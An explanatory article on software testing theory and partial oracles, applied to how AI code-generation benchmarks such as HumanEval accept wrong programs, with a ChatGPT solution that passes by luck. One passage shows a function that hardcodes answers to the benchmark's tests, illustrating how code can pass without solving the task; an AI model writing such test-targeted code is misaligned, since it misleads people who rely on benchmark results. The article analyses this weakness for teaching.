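# Behavioural test suites as partial oracles: how incomplete programs pass, and what this does to code-generation benchmarks

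## Tests, specifications and oracles

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. A test suite is a collection of these checks, and a program passes the suite if it passes every check. For most software, passing a suite is the main evidence that the program works. Test suites are also the usual way to grade code written by AI systems. A benchmark sets a programming task, runs the AI's answer against a suite, and counts the task as solved if the answer passes. But a suite covers only some of the inputs a program can receive and checks only some of what the program does with them, so a program can pass even if it is wrong or parts of it are missing.

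A small example task is to take two lists and return the numbers that appear in both, each once, in ascending order. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the answer is [2, 3].

That description is a specification, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for every permitted input. The permitted inputs here are pairs of lists of numbers, so the description does not cover lists of words. More than one output can be acceptable for the same input. Without the phrase about ascending order, [3, 2] would be as good an answer as [2, 3]. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) reserve the word "specification" for something more abstract, the true requirement, which differs from the written task whenever the task is vague or mistaken.

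An implementation is a program meant to satisfy a specification. Two implementations of the same task can behave identically while sharing almost no code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes measures of textual similarity unreliable for grading programs. Graders run the program instead.

A behavioural test is one such run on a chosen input, with a check, called an assertion, on what an observer can see from outside. In Python, a test for the task above might read `assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]`. This runs the function `common` on the two lists and reports a failure unless the result equals `[2, 3]`. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the idea of assertions to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer to write them and a separate tester to check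 them.

A test oracle is anything that determines whether an observed result is correct. An assertion is one example. Others are a person who judges the output and a reference implementation, which is an existing program whose behaviour graders treat as correct and compare with that of other programs.

### Correct programs and passing programs

A little notation makes the gap between passing and being correct exact. Let D be the set of permitted inputs, and for each input x in D let A(x) be the set of acceptable outputs. Write p(x) for what program p does on x. A crash, or a run that never ends, counts as an unacceptable output unless the specification allows it. Then

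- p is **correct** if p(x) belongs to A(x) for every x in D.

A test suite consists of a finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with its own assertion. Let Bᵢ be the set of outputs that the assertion for xᵢ accepts. Then

- p **passes** if p(xᵢ) belongs to Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Suppose that no assertion rejects an acceptable output, so that A(xᵢ) is contained in Bᵢ for every i. Then every correct program passes, because its output on each tested input xᵢ is in A(xᵢ) and therefore in Bᵢ.

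The programs that pass a test suite usually include some that are wrong or incomplete, which is called false acceptance. For example, if a correct program is changed to return nonsense on a single input that the suite does not try, it is now wrong but still passes every test. To eliminate false acceptance, a suite would have to try every permitted input and accept exactly the acceptable outputs. This is impossible for a function that takes two lists of numbers, because there are infinitely many such pairs.

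A small example shows how many wrong behaviours can pass a test suite. Suppose a program must say whether a number is even, and the only permitted inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. With two possible answers for each input, there are sixteen possible patterns of behaviour, and only one is correct. Four patterns pass a suite that tests 0 and 1, and three of those are wrong. Adding a test on 2 leaves two patterns, the correct one and one that gives the wrong answer for 3.

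A guarantee that correct programs pass every test is weak on its own. It was the only requirement for an oracle in Gourlay's older mathematical framework, which Staats and colleagues set out to extend. They point out that an oracle that passes every program meets this requirement. They add that the requirement places no constraint on the oracle when the program under test is wrong, which they half suggest may always be the case.

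Even this weak guarantee fails if one assertion is too strict. If some Bᵢ leaves out an output y that belongs to A(xᵢ), any correct program can be changed to return y on xᵢ. The changed program is still correct, because y is acceptable, but it fails the suite, which is a false rejection. In an example from Staats and colleagues, the expected value is one and a third and the program produces 1.3334. That is accurate enough for the application, but the oracle rejects it. The common-elements task would have the same problem if its description omitted "in ascending order" but the assertion still required [2, 3].

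Vague task descriptions also cause false rejections in AI benchmarks. Liu and colleagues note that a task often doesn't specify which inputs are permitted or how the function should handle errors. A model can then fill the gap reasonably and still fail, because the test writer filled it differently. The same suite can reject some correct programs because one assertion is too strict, and accept incorrect ones because it doesn't test the inputs on which they fail.

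Staats and colleagues call an oracle *complete* if it accepts every correct result (no false rejections), *sound* if every result it accepts is correct (no false acceptances), and *perfect* if it is both. Barr and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the same way, but other writers call an assertion "sound" if it never raises a false alarm, which is what these two papers call complete. According to Staats and colleagues, most people who build oracles in practice aim for completeness, and the oracles are rarely sound.

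### What makes an oracle partial

William Howden first used the term "test oracle" in 1978. Four years later Elaine Weyuker published a paper on what she called non-testable programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already know. A tester can't compare the output of such a program with the right answer, but can often tell that a particular output is wrong. For example, 1.7 can't be the sine of a real angle, because all such sines lie between −1 and 1. A check that can expose some incorrect outputs without supplying the correct one is a partial oracle, in a sense that goes back to Weyuker's paper.

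Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function, meaning a function that has no value for some of its arguments. Each argument is a sequence of actions on a program and observed responses, and the value is either true or false. They define the "ground truth" as an oracle that has a value for every sequence and is always right, but they say nobody can know it except in trivial cases.

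The term "partial oracle" also covers particular techniques. An invariant, a condition that must hold whenever the program runs, is a partial oracle because any violation reveals a fault, but a program can satisfy it and still be wrong in other ways. A metamorphic relation is a condition that links the results of several runs. For example, if a program is supposed to compute eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. But a program that computes 2ˣ by mistake also satisfies the relation for every input, and so does one that always returns 1.

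The literature uses "partial" both for an oracle that gives no verdict on some behaviour and for one that checks only part of the behaviour it judges. The difference matters less in a benchmark that marks a program as correct once all its tests pass, because such a benchmark treats every missing verdict as an acceptance.

A test suite can be partial in three ways, and the common-elements task is simple enough to show all of them.

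The fault may appear only on an input that nobody tried. Inputs here include more than the two lists. Barr and colleagues count anything that can affect the program's behaviour as a stimulus, including configuration settings, the contents of a database and the state of a device. A suite that varies the lists but always runs on one machine tests only one setting of everything else.

The assertion may be loose, so that Bᵢ contains outputs that A(xᵢ) does not. An assertion that checks only the length of the result accepts [2, 3] for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], but it also accepts [3, 2] and [40, 41]. Adding more inputs with the same loose check helps little, because a function that returned a list of arbitrary numbers of the right length would pass every test.

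A fault can also lie in something the test never observes. Suppose a version of the function first sorts the caller's first list in place. It correctly returns [2, 3], but it has changed the list from [5, 3, 2, 8] to [2, 3, 5, 8], and any other part of the program that relied on the old order will break. If the specification forbids changing the inputs, this version is wrong, but no assertion about the returned value will reveal it. The p(x) in the definitions has to include every effect the specification mentions, while a typical test records only one. Barr and colleagues list many things a tester might observe, from database state and running time to power consumption and the heat a device gives off.

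The choices of inputs and observations also affect each other. Staats and colleagues describe a program that keeps internal state from one step to the next. An oracle that checks this state can catch a corrupted value early. A longer test gives the value more time to reach the output, where an ordinary assertion can catch it, so checking the internal state is less necessary.

### A function that passes by luck

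The common-elements task is a real benchmark problem. It is number 58 in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises from OpenAI, and Liu and colleagues, whose study adds many more tests to that benchmark, use it as their opening example. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, wrote a solution that amounts to this, with shorter names:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a) & set(b))
    shared.sort()
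    return list(set(shared))
```

A Python list keeps its items in a definite order, but a Python set holds each item once and has no guaranteed order. The line that begins with `shared =` turns both lists into sets and makes a list of the items they share. The next line sorts that list, so ending there with `return shared` would have been correct. The last line instead converts the sorted list to a set and back again, perhaps to remove duplicates, although none can be left by then. After that conversion, the list is no longer guaranteed to be sorted.

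HumanEval's tests do not catch the mistake. The first three rows below show inputs from the benchmark, and the last shows one that Liu and colleagues added.

| First list | Second list | Correct result | Result of ChatGPT's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

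In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues remark that the conversion "luckily works" on the benchmark's tests. It works on those tests because of how Python stores sets.

Python keeps the members of a set in a row of numbered slots. To place a new member, it computes a whole number, the hash, from the member and divides the hash by the number of slots. The remainder is the number of the slot it tries first. Hettinger gives this rule in the opening comment of *set object implementation*, the source code for sets in CPython, the standard version of Python. When a program later goes through the set, Python returns the members in order of slot number, lowest first.

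The hash of a small whole number is nearly always the number itself, as josh.r (2019) explained on Python's bug tracker to a user who had noticed sets printing in apparently sorted order. A small set has eight slots, so the numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in ascending order without being sorted. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by eight, so it goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 in slot 1 and 6 in slot 6, and the resulting order is [8, 1, 6].

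HumanEval nearly caught this. In all three benchmark inputs in the table, the number 8 is in the first list but not the second, so it is never a common element. If one of the second lists had been [3, 2, 8], the function would have returned [8, 2, 3] and failed.

A test with longer lists of small numbers could have missed the fault that three numbers expose. In Hettinger's code, a set with eight slots grows to 32 when it gains a fifth member, so every number from 0 to 31 then has its own slot, in ascending order. If the two lists had 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 in common, ChatGPT's function would return them correctly sorted.

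Every assertion in this example is exact and compares the whole returned list, including its order, with the right answer. The suite lacked an input that exposed the fault. With a looser assertion that compared the two lists as sets, ignoring order, even [6, 8, 1] would have passed.

The accident also depends on the software that runs the test. josh.r warned that other versions of CPython, or other Python interpreters, could produce a different order, since Python doesn't specify one. ChatGPT's function might fail there on the same tests it passes here, even if neither the function nor the suite has changed.

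## What a finite set of passed tests can establish

A function can pass a test suite without implementing any part of the task. The one below looks up its inputs in a table of answers to three of HumanEval's tests for the common-elements task.

```python
answers = {
    ((4, 3, 2, 8), ()): [],
    ((5, 3, 2, 8), (3, 2)): [2, 3],
    ((4, 3, 2, 8), (3, 2, 4)): [2, 3, 4],
}

def common(a, b):
    return answers.get((tuple(a), tuple(b)), "banana")
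```

The program returns the word "banana" for any pair of lists not in its table. A fourth test would expose it, but whoever wrote it could add a fourth line to the table, and could do the same for every later test. An incorrect program of this kind can pass any finite suite that leaves out some permitted input, provided that the specification rules out at least one output for that input.

Passed tests do not by themselves establish even that a program works on most inputs. A function that takes one 64-bit integer has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. A program that only looks up answers in a table of 1,000 entries would pass the 1,000 matching tests and fail on almost every other input. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, argues that benchmarks should require formal proofs as well as passed tests, based partly on the milder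 case of a program that is wrong only on untested inputs.

The argument concerns only which programs the test results rule out, so it holds even though few programmers would hand in a table like this and nobody could write one without seeing the tests. Inferring that a program is correct because it passed also requires an assumption about the program, such as that its author was trying to solve the task or that it treats similar inputs similarly. That assumption may be very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the tests, and it is less justified if the author wrote the code to pass them.

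### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of this limit is Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". People usually quote it alone, but in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Dijkstra presents it as a corollary of an argument about hardware.

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would therefore perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases.

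Dijkstra concluded that a tester cannot convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct as long as they treat it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra explained that someone who has studied the internal structure may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Fewer tests are then necessary, and Dijkstra saw no reason why the number needed for software could not eventually fall to zero.

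Another way around the limit is to make a narrower claim. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of claiming only that a function works for any date within 10,000 years of today. That covers about 7.3 million dates, and a computer can test them all.

### When a criterion would be enough

Testers rarely choose inputs with no plan at all. They follow a criterion, a rule about what a suite must contain, such as "run every line of the program at least once". Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), asked what a criterion would need for a passed suite to demonstrate that a program has no errors. Their answer uses two properties:

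- A criterion is **reliable** for a program if all suites that meet it give the same result. Either the program passes every one of them, or it fails every one.
- A criterion is **valid** for a program if, whenever the program is wrong, it fails at least one suite that meets the criterion.

If a criterion has both properties, passing a single suite that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed but was wrong. By validity, it would fail some other suite that meets the criterion. By reliability, it would then fail every such suite, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

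ChatGPT's faulty common-elements function shows how a criterion can have one property and lack the other. The criterion "use only whole numbers from 0 to 7" is reliable but not valid. In the standard version of Python, a set of such numbers always comes out in ascending order, so the function passes every suite that meets the criterion. The criterion "include a test in which the lists share three numbers" is valid but not reliable, because the function passes if the shared numbers are 2, 3 and 4 and fails if they are 1, 6 and 8.

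Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any one program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If the program is correct, it passes every test and both properties hold trivially. If the program is wrong and the criterion isn't valid, the program passes every suite that meets the criterion, which makes the criterion reliable. So a tester who has shown that a criterion is reliable may have shown only that the criterion never finds the fault.

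The theorem is easy, but it is hard to show that a criterion has the properties for a program whose correctness is still in doubt. Goodenough and Gerhart recognised that the practical value of their result depended on this, and they gave examples in which running every statement, or even every path through a program, was not enough.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of tests "reliable" for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is wrong. A small reliable set always exists, because one failing input is enough for a wrong program and any set, even an empty one, is enough for a correct program. But choosing a set this way requires already knowing whether the program is correct. Howden proved that no algorithm can produce a reliable set for every program.

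No strategy can produce a finite reliable set of tests for every program. To see why, take any program M and build a second program P that receives a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification of P is "always return 0", then P is correct exactly when M never stops. A computer could therefore use such a strategy to generate tests for P, run them, and learn whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this.

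This rules out a testing strategy that is reliable for all programs, but not one that is reliable for a limited class. Howden went on to describe classes of programs and errors for which testing different execution paths is reliable.

### Cases where finite testing settles correctness

Suppose a tester knows a finite list of programs that contains both the program under test and a correct one. For each incorrect program on the list, the tester can pick an input on which it fails. If the program under test passes all of these tests, it must be correct, because every incorrect program on the list fails at least one. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that a finite set of tests suffices here and that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs on the list.

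The tests do not check that the program is on the list. Each of the following cases depends on knowledge of this kind, which the tester has to get elsewhere.

A program that takes a single 32-bit input has at most 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a modern computer can try them all. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision* (Zimmermann, 2020) did this for functions of one input from two mathematical libraries, one from the GNU project and one from Intel. It compared their results on all 4,278,190,080 values of the 32-bit format for fractional numbers, leaving out infinities and the codes for "not a number", with those of MPFR, a library that guarantees correctly rounded results. The developers of the programming language Rust have a similar test that runs through every 32-bit pattern in about an hour. They consider it infeasible for larger formats. At the same speed, testing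 every 64-bit pattern would take about 490,000 years, and so would testing every pair of 32-bit inputs, since there are 2⁶⁴ of each.

*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest error that exists for 32-bit functions of one input. For larger formats, the researchers had to search for bad inputs, so the largest error they found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

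Even enumeration requires the assumption that the result depends only on the listed input. If a function also reads the clock, draws a random number or counts its calls, one run per input is not enough. A function that starts to fail at its five-billionth call would pass a single run over all 4.3 billion inputs.

Suppose a program computes a polynomial p in one variable, the correct answer is a polynomial q, and both are known to have degree at most d. If the program gives the right answer at d + 1 different points, it is correct on every input. A polynomial of degree d, such as x³ − 2x + 5 with d = 3, equals zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. The difference p − q has degree at most d and equals zero at all d + 1 tested points, so it is zero everywhere, and p and q are the same polynomial.

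For example, the sum of the squares from 1² to n² is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, a polynomial of degree 3. If a program is known to compute a polynomial of degree at most 3, four tests, on n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, are enough to establish whether it computes this sum. Without that condition, a wrong program can pass all four tests. A program that adds n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the right answer does so, because the extra term is zero on each test, but for n = 4 it returns 54 instead of 30. Someone has to read the code to learn that the degree is at most 3, for instance by checking that it consists of a few additions and multiplications with no branches. This is what Dijkstra meant by taking the structure into account.

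With n variables, a tester who chooses the points by a fixed scheme may need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ of them, according to *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (Lipton, 2009). For degree 3 and ten variables, that is about a million. Choosing points at random takes far fewer tests. If a tester draws the value of each variable at random from a set of s numbers, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere will equal zero with probability at most d/s. With degree 3 and a set of three million numbers, a wrong program has at most one chance in a million of passing a single test, however many variables there are. Lipton and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker version of this result in 1978 for software engineers working on program testing. The result is now widely used in cryptography. *Spot checking polynomial identities* (Cook, 2026) mentions its use in zero-knowledge proofs, which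 convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

One random test can be such strong evidence here because a low-degree polynomial that differs from the correct one at all differs from it almost everywhere. This isn't true of ordinary programs, since a single `if` statement can make a program wrong on exactly one input.

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its next state depends only on its current state and the input. Ticket gates, network protocols and the control logic of many devices work roughly like this. A tester can't try every input sequence, because there are infinitely many. But a finite test suite can still establish whether the machine is correct if the tester knows the maximum number of states it can have. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a practical method for this in the 1970s, now called the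 W-method.

Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate the method with a machine that reads words made of the letters a and b. It should accept a word if the second-to-last letter is a. The correct machine has four states, because it needs to remember only whether each of the last two letters was an a. A test gives the machine a word and checks whether it accepts or rejects it. The tester builds each word from three parts:

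1. a word that takes the correct machine to one of its states: the empty word, a, aa or ab;
2. any sequence of at most k + 1 letters, where k is the number of extra states the tested machine might have;
3. an ending that helps to tell which state the machine is now in: either nothing or the letter a.

If the tested machine has at most four states, k is 0 and the middle part has at most one letter. The recipe then gives fourteen distinct words, the longest of which has four letters. If a machine with at most four states gives the right verdict on all fourteen, it gives the right verdict on every word, however long.

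A machine with more states could pass and still be wrong, for example by counting letters, behaving correctly for the first four, and accepting everything after that. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses this construction to show that no finite suite can guarantee correctness without some assumption about the machine, because a machine can always go wrong on inputs longer than the longest test.

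They also doubt that testers can usually justify a small bound on the number of states, because one additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double it. In the example from Kocsis and colleagues, the suite has 15 × 2ᵏ − 1 words, where k is the number of extra states allowed for. With one extra variable, the machine may have eight states instead of four, and the suite grows from 14 words to 239. With two extra variables the suite grows to 61,439 words, and with three to about four billion.

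Chow faced the same difficulty in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), where the tester generates test sequences from a design that may contain mistakes, and a person compares the responses with the specification. The guarantee requires a bound on the number of states in the correct design, which nobody has. Chow wrote that "human judgment" must supply the estimate. In three trials with pencil and paper, Chow assumed that the correct version had exactly as many states as the design being tested. One of the designs, a process-control module with five states and four kinds of input, needed 48 test sequences. They revealed a subtle error that a suite covering every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed. The method can therefore be useful even if the bound is a guess, but a passed suite is then no more reliable than that guess.

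Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with an assumption they consider more realistic, that every state of the tested machine lies within a few inputs of one that the known access words reach. Machines that meet this condition can have far more states, and they prove that suites from several standard methods, including Chow's, are already complete for these machines. The assumption still excludes a machine that works for a thousand inputs and then fails. Judging whether that exclusion is reasonable requires other information about the machine.

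### Passing random tests

For most programs, nobody can justify an assumption strong enough to settle whether they are correct. A tester can still ask the weaker question of how often the program fails.

Suppose the tester draws inputs independently at random from some distribution, and the assertions catch every failure. Let e be the failure rate, the probability that the program fails on a single draw. The program then passes k tests with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. Amrollahi and colleagues work out an example with a program that fails on one input in 10,000. With e = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, the probability that the program passes every test and its fault goes undetected is about 0.905.

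The same formula gives a bound on the failure rate of a program that has passed. Suppose it has passed n tests without a failure. If e were large, this would have been unlikely. The largest e for which it would still have happened at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small e, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so e ≈ 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three. It gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n independent trials without a failure. A tester needs about 30,000 passed tests to bring the bound down to 0.0001.

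| Passed tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Chance that a program with e = 0.0001 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.0% |
| 770 | 0.39% | 92.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 90.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A suite of 770 tests is large for most programming exercises, but a program that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of about 0.4%. Whether that is good enough depends on how people use the program. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with probability about pᴺ, so p has to be extremely close to 1 in a large program. Similarly, if a program calls 100 components in turn and each fails independently on 0.39% of its calls, all 100 calls succeed only about 68% of the time.

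The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a program that has passed is correct, or even that its failure rate is below the bound. The share of passing programs that are correct also depends on how many were correct to begin with. Suppose that half of 1,000 programs are correct and the other half each have a failure rate of 0.1%. After 770 random tests each, all 500 correct programs will have passed, and so will about 231 of the wrong ones. Nearly a third of the programs that passed are therefore wrong, although their failure rate is well below the bound of 0.39%.

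Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, sought a theory that would give the number of tests needed to guarantee correctness with a given probability, without assuming how likely failures are or how inputs are distributed in use. Random sampling of inputs alone can't provide this guarantee for every possible fault. If a program fails on exactly one 64-bit integer, 30,000 or even 30 billion random draws will almost certainly miss it.

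A common target for life-critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The rule of three implies that a test would have to run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure to support that rate at 95% confidence. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued on these grounds in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly establish such rates for software. They extended the conclusion to systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. Reliability calculations for those systems assume that the versions fail independently, and confirming this to the required precision would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

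### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that none of the tests failed. Random testing yields more information. A tester can also record which paths each input takes through the program, or which kinds of response it produces, and look at how often new ones still appear.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals at random and want to know how many species they have missed. If many species in the sample turned up only once, there are probably more to find. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that testers use the ecologists' estimators, with program behaviours in place of species. The simplest, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the probability that the next test will show a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests.

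If behaviour i appears with probability pᵢ on each draw, the expected number of behaviours that appear exactly once in n draws is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all behaviours. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the probability that behaviour i appears on the last draw and on none of the n − 1 draws before it. The sum is therefore the probability that the last draw produces a new behaviour, which for large n is close to the probability that the next draw does.

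Suppose 1,000 random inputs take 40 different paths through a program, and six of the paths appear only once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. A related estimator by the statistician Anne Chao also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice. If three paths appear twice, the estimated minimum number of unseen paths is 6²/(2 × 3) = 6.

These estimates cover only behaviours that the tester can tell apart, and a fault may not produce a distinct one. ChatGPT's common-elements function has no branches of its own, so every input takes the same path. After two tests, the estimated chance of finding a new path is zero, but the function is still wrong. Counting failures as a separate kind of behaviour would reveal the fault only after an input had triggered it and an assertion had caught it. The estimators are most useful in long campaigns of automatic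 testing, where they can help a tester decide whether to continue.

### Random tests and selected tests

The formulas above assume independent draws from a known distribution. Most real suites meet neither condition, because people write the tests by hand and each new one tends to resemble the last. The three inputs in the lookup table at the start are typical. The first list is always [4, 3, 2, 8] or [5, 3, 2, 8], and the second is empty or repeats some of its small numbers. If a suite of 770 tests consists of 77 situations with ten near-copies of each, and the copies always pass or fail together, it provides only 77 independent pieces of evidence. Even if the 77 situations were a random sample, the bound would be 3.9% instead of 0.39%.

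The distribution matters as much as the number of draws, because a program's failure rate depends on how its inputs are chosen. If a tester of ChatGPT's function draws two lists of five different numbers between one and a million, only about one pair of lists in five billion will have two numbers in common. The right answer is then nearly always an empty list or a single number, which the function gets right, so 30,000 random tests would almost certainly all pass. If the tester instead draws one list and passes it in twice, the two lists share all five numbers, and the function will often return them in the wrong order. A handful of these tests would expose the error. The rule of three therefore applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs.

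A bound holds in real use only if the tests come from the same distribution as users' inputs, which developers seldom know before release. Those inputs also change over time and cluster. A calendar program that fails on 29 February fails on one of the 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle (0.07%), but on that day it gives a wrong answer to everyone who asks about the current date.

That program also shows why it helps to choose tests by hand. It would pass 770 tests on random dates 59% of the time, and a tester would need about 4,400 of them for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Anyone who has worked with calendars would try 29 February at once. The advantage of hand-picked tests can be far greater. If a function fails only when its 64-bit input is zero, a random test has about one chance in 18 billion billion of finding the fault, but most testers would try zero early on.

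The table of bounds therefore does not measure how good a hand-written suite is. Ten well-chosen tests can be more useful than thousands of random ones if the program has the kind of fault that the tester had in mind. But a hand-written suite does not put a number on the risk from faults that nobody anticipated. Amrollahi and colleagues likewise accept that selected tests raise the chance of hitting known kinds of bug, but point out that this does not help with regions of the input that nobody thought of.

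The binary search in Java's standard library finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. It used to compute the middle position as `(lo + hi) / 2`. In an array of more than a billion elements, the sum of the two positions can exceed the largest 32-bit integer, about 2.1 billion, and wrap around to a negative number. The fault went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used an array that large. Random tests on arrays of ordinary size could not have triggered it, but a tester who suspected overflow could have found it with a single large array.

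## How test suites leave behaviour unchecked

Every search of a non-empty array ran the faulty line in Java's binary search, so nearly any test of the function ran it too. The tests passed because the line goes wrong only in very large arrays. Running faulty code is only the first of four things that must happen before a test catches a fault:

1. The faulty code runs.
2. The program's state goes wrong, meaning that a variable, file or database record gets a value it shouldn't have.
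3. The error reaches the output.
4. An assertion checks that part of the output and rejects it.

The RIPR model in testing textbooks lists four conditions for a test to detect a fault: reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. If any one of them is not met, the test passes despite the fault.

A shop gives customers with at least 100 loyalty points one dollar off for every complete ten points, and the amount due never falls below zero. The function below has one fault: it uses `round`, which turns 12.7 into 13, so a customer with 127 points gets 13 dollars off instead of 12.

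```python
def amount_due(price, points):
    discount = 0
    if points >= 100:
        discount = round(points / 10)
    return max(0, price - discount)
```

All four of these tests pass:

| Price | Points | Correct result | Function's result | Assertion | Why the test misses the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | result == 50 | The faulty line doesn't run |
| 50 | 120 | 38 | 38 | result == 38 | 120 / 10 is already a whole number, so the discount is right |
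| 10 | 127 | 0 | 0 | result == 0 | The discount is wrong, but 12 and 13 both bring the price down to zero |
| 50 | 127 | 38 | 37 | result < 50 | The result is wrong, but the assertion accepts it |

Changing the last assertion to `result == 38` would expose the fault. The other three tests already compare the result with the exact answer, so only different inputs would strengthen them.

As in the test with 120 points, the faulty line in the binary search ran but computed the right value. Suppose an array holds 1.5 billion numbers. The first midpoint is (0 + 1,499,999,999) / 2, or 749,999,999 after rounding down, which is correct. If the item is in the upper half, the next sum is 750,000,000 + 1,499,999,999 = 2,249,999,999. This wraps around to −2,044,967,297, which gives a negative midpoint, and Java stops with an error. If the item is in the lower half, every later sum is smaller and the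 search succeeds, so even a tester with an array this big could have missed the fault.

The code dates from the late 1990s, when few computers had enough memory for such an array. Joshua Bloch, who wrote it, described the fault in 2006, after it had broken a user's program. Writing the midpoint as `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` avoids the large sum.

### Combinations of options

Some faults appear only when several inputs have particular values at the same time. A program with 20 on/off options has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of settings. At one second per test, trying them all on a single input file would take about 12 days.

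A common compromise is pairwise testing, in which the suite covers all four on/off combinations of every pair of options. Twenty options form 190 pairs, which gives 760 combinations, and eight tests can cover them all.

One such suite has every option off in test 8 and each option on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each option. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is more than enough. Any two options are both off in test 8, and both on in at least one other test because 4 + 4 is more than 7. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because their sets of four are different but equally large.

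The same eight tests can miss a fault that depends on three options. Here are three that satisfy the rule:

| Option | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Test 7 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| B | on | on | off | off | on | on | off | off |
| C | off | off | on | on | on | on | off | off |

No test has exactly one or all three of A, B and C on. If the program crashes whenever all three are on, it passes every test despite crashing in 131,072 of its settings, an eighth of the total. Eight settings chosen at random would catch this crash about two times in three, but they might not cover every pair. A larger suite can cover every setting of every three options and still miss a fault that needs four.

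### Assertions that accept too much

When a command-line program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system. By convention, 0 means success. A test might run an image converter on a photograph and check only that the exit code is 0. A converter that returns 0 passes this test even if it writes a blank image or no file at all. The Unix command `true`, which does nothing and returns 0, would also pass.

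Adding tests that expect an error code for damaged files would rule out `true`. But a program that only detected damaged files and never converted anything could pass those tests too.

Testers write loose assertions partly because output often contains dates, temporary file names or other details that change from run to run, so an exact comparison would reject correct programs. A tester can remove the changing parts before comparing the rest, but checking the exit code takes less work. ProgramBench, a benchmark in which AI agents must rebuild whole programs, filters out tests with assertions this weak.

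### Speed, concurrency and crashes

Many requirements, such as speed on large inputs, concern something other than the result of one undisturbed run. A function that looks for duplicates by comparing every pair of items makes about 500,000 comparisons on a list of 1,000 and finishes almost immediately. On a list of a million, it makes about 500 billion and may be too slow to use. The function still passes a test that only checks for the exact result on a short list.

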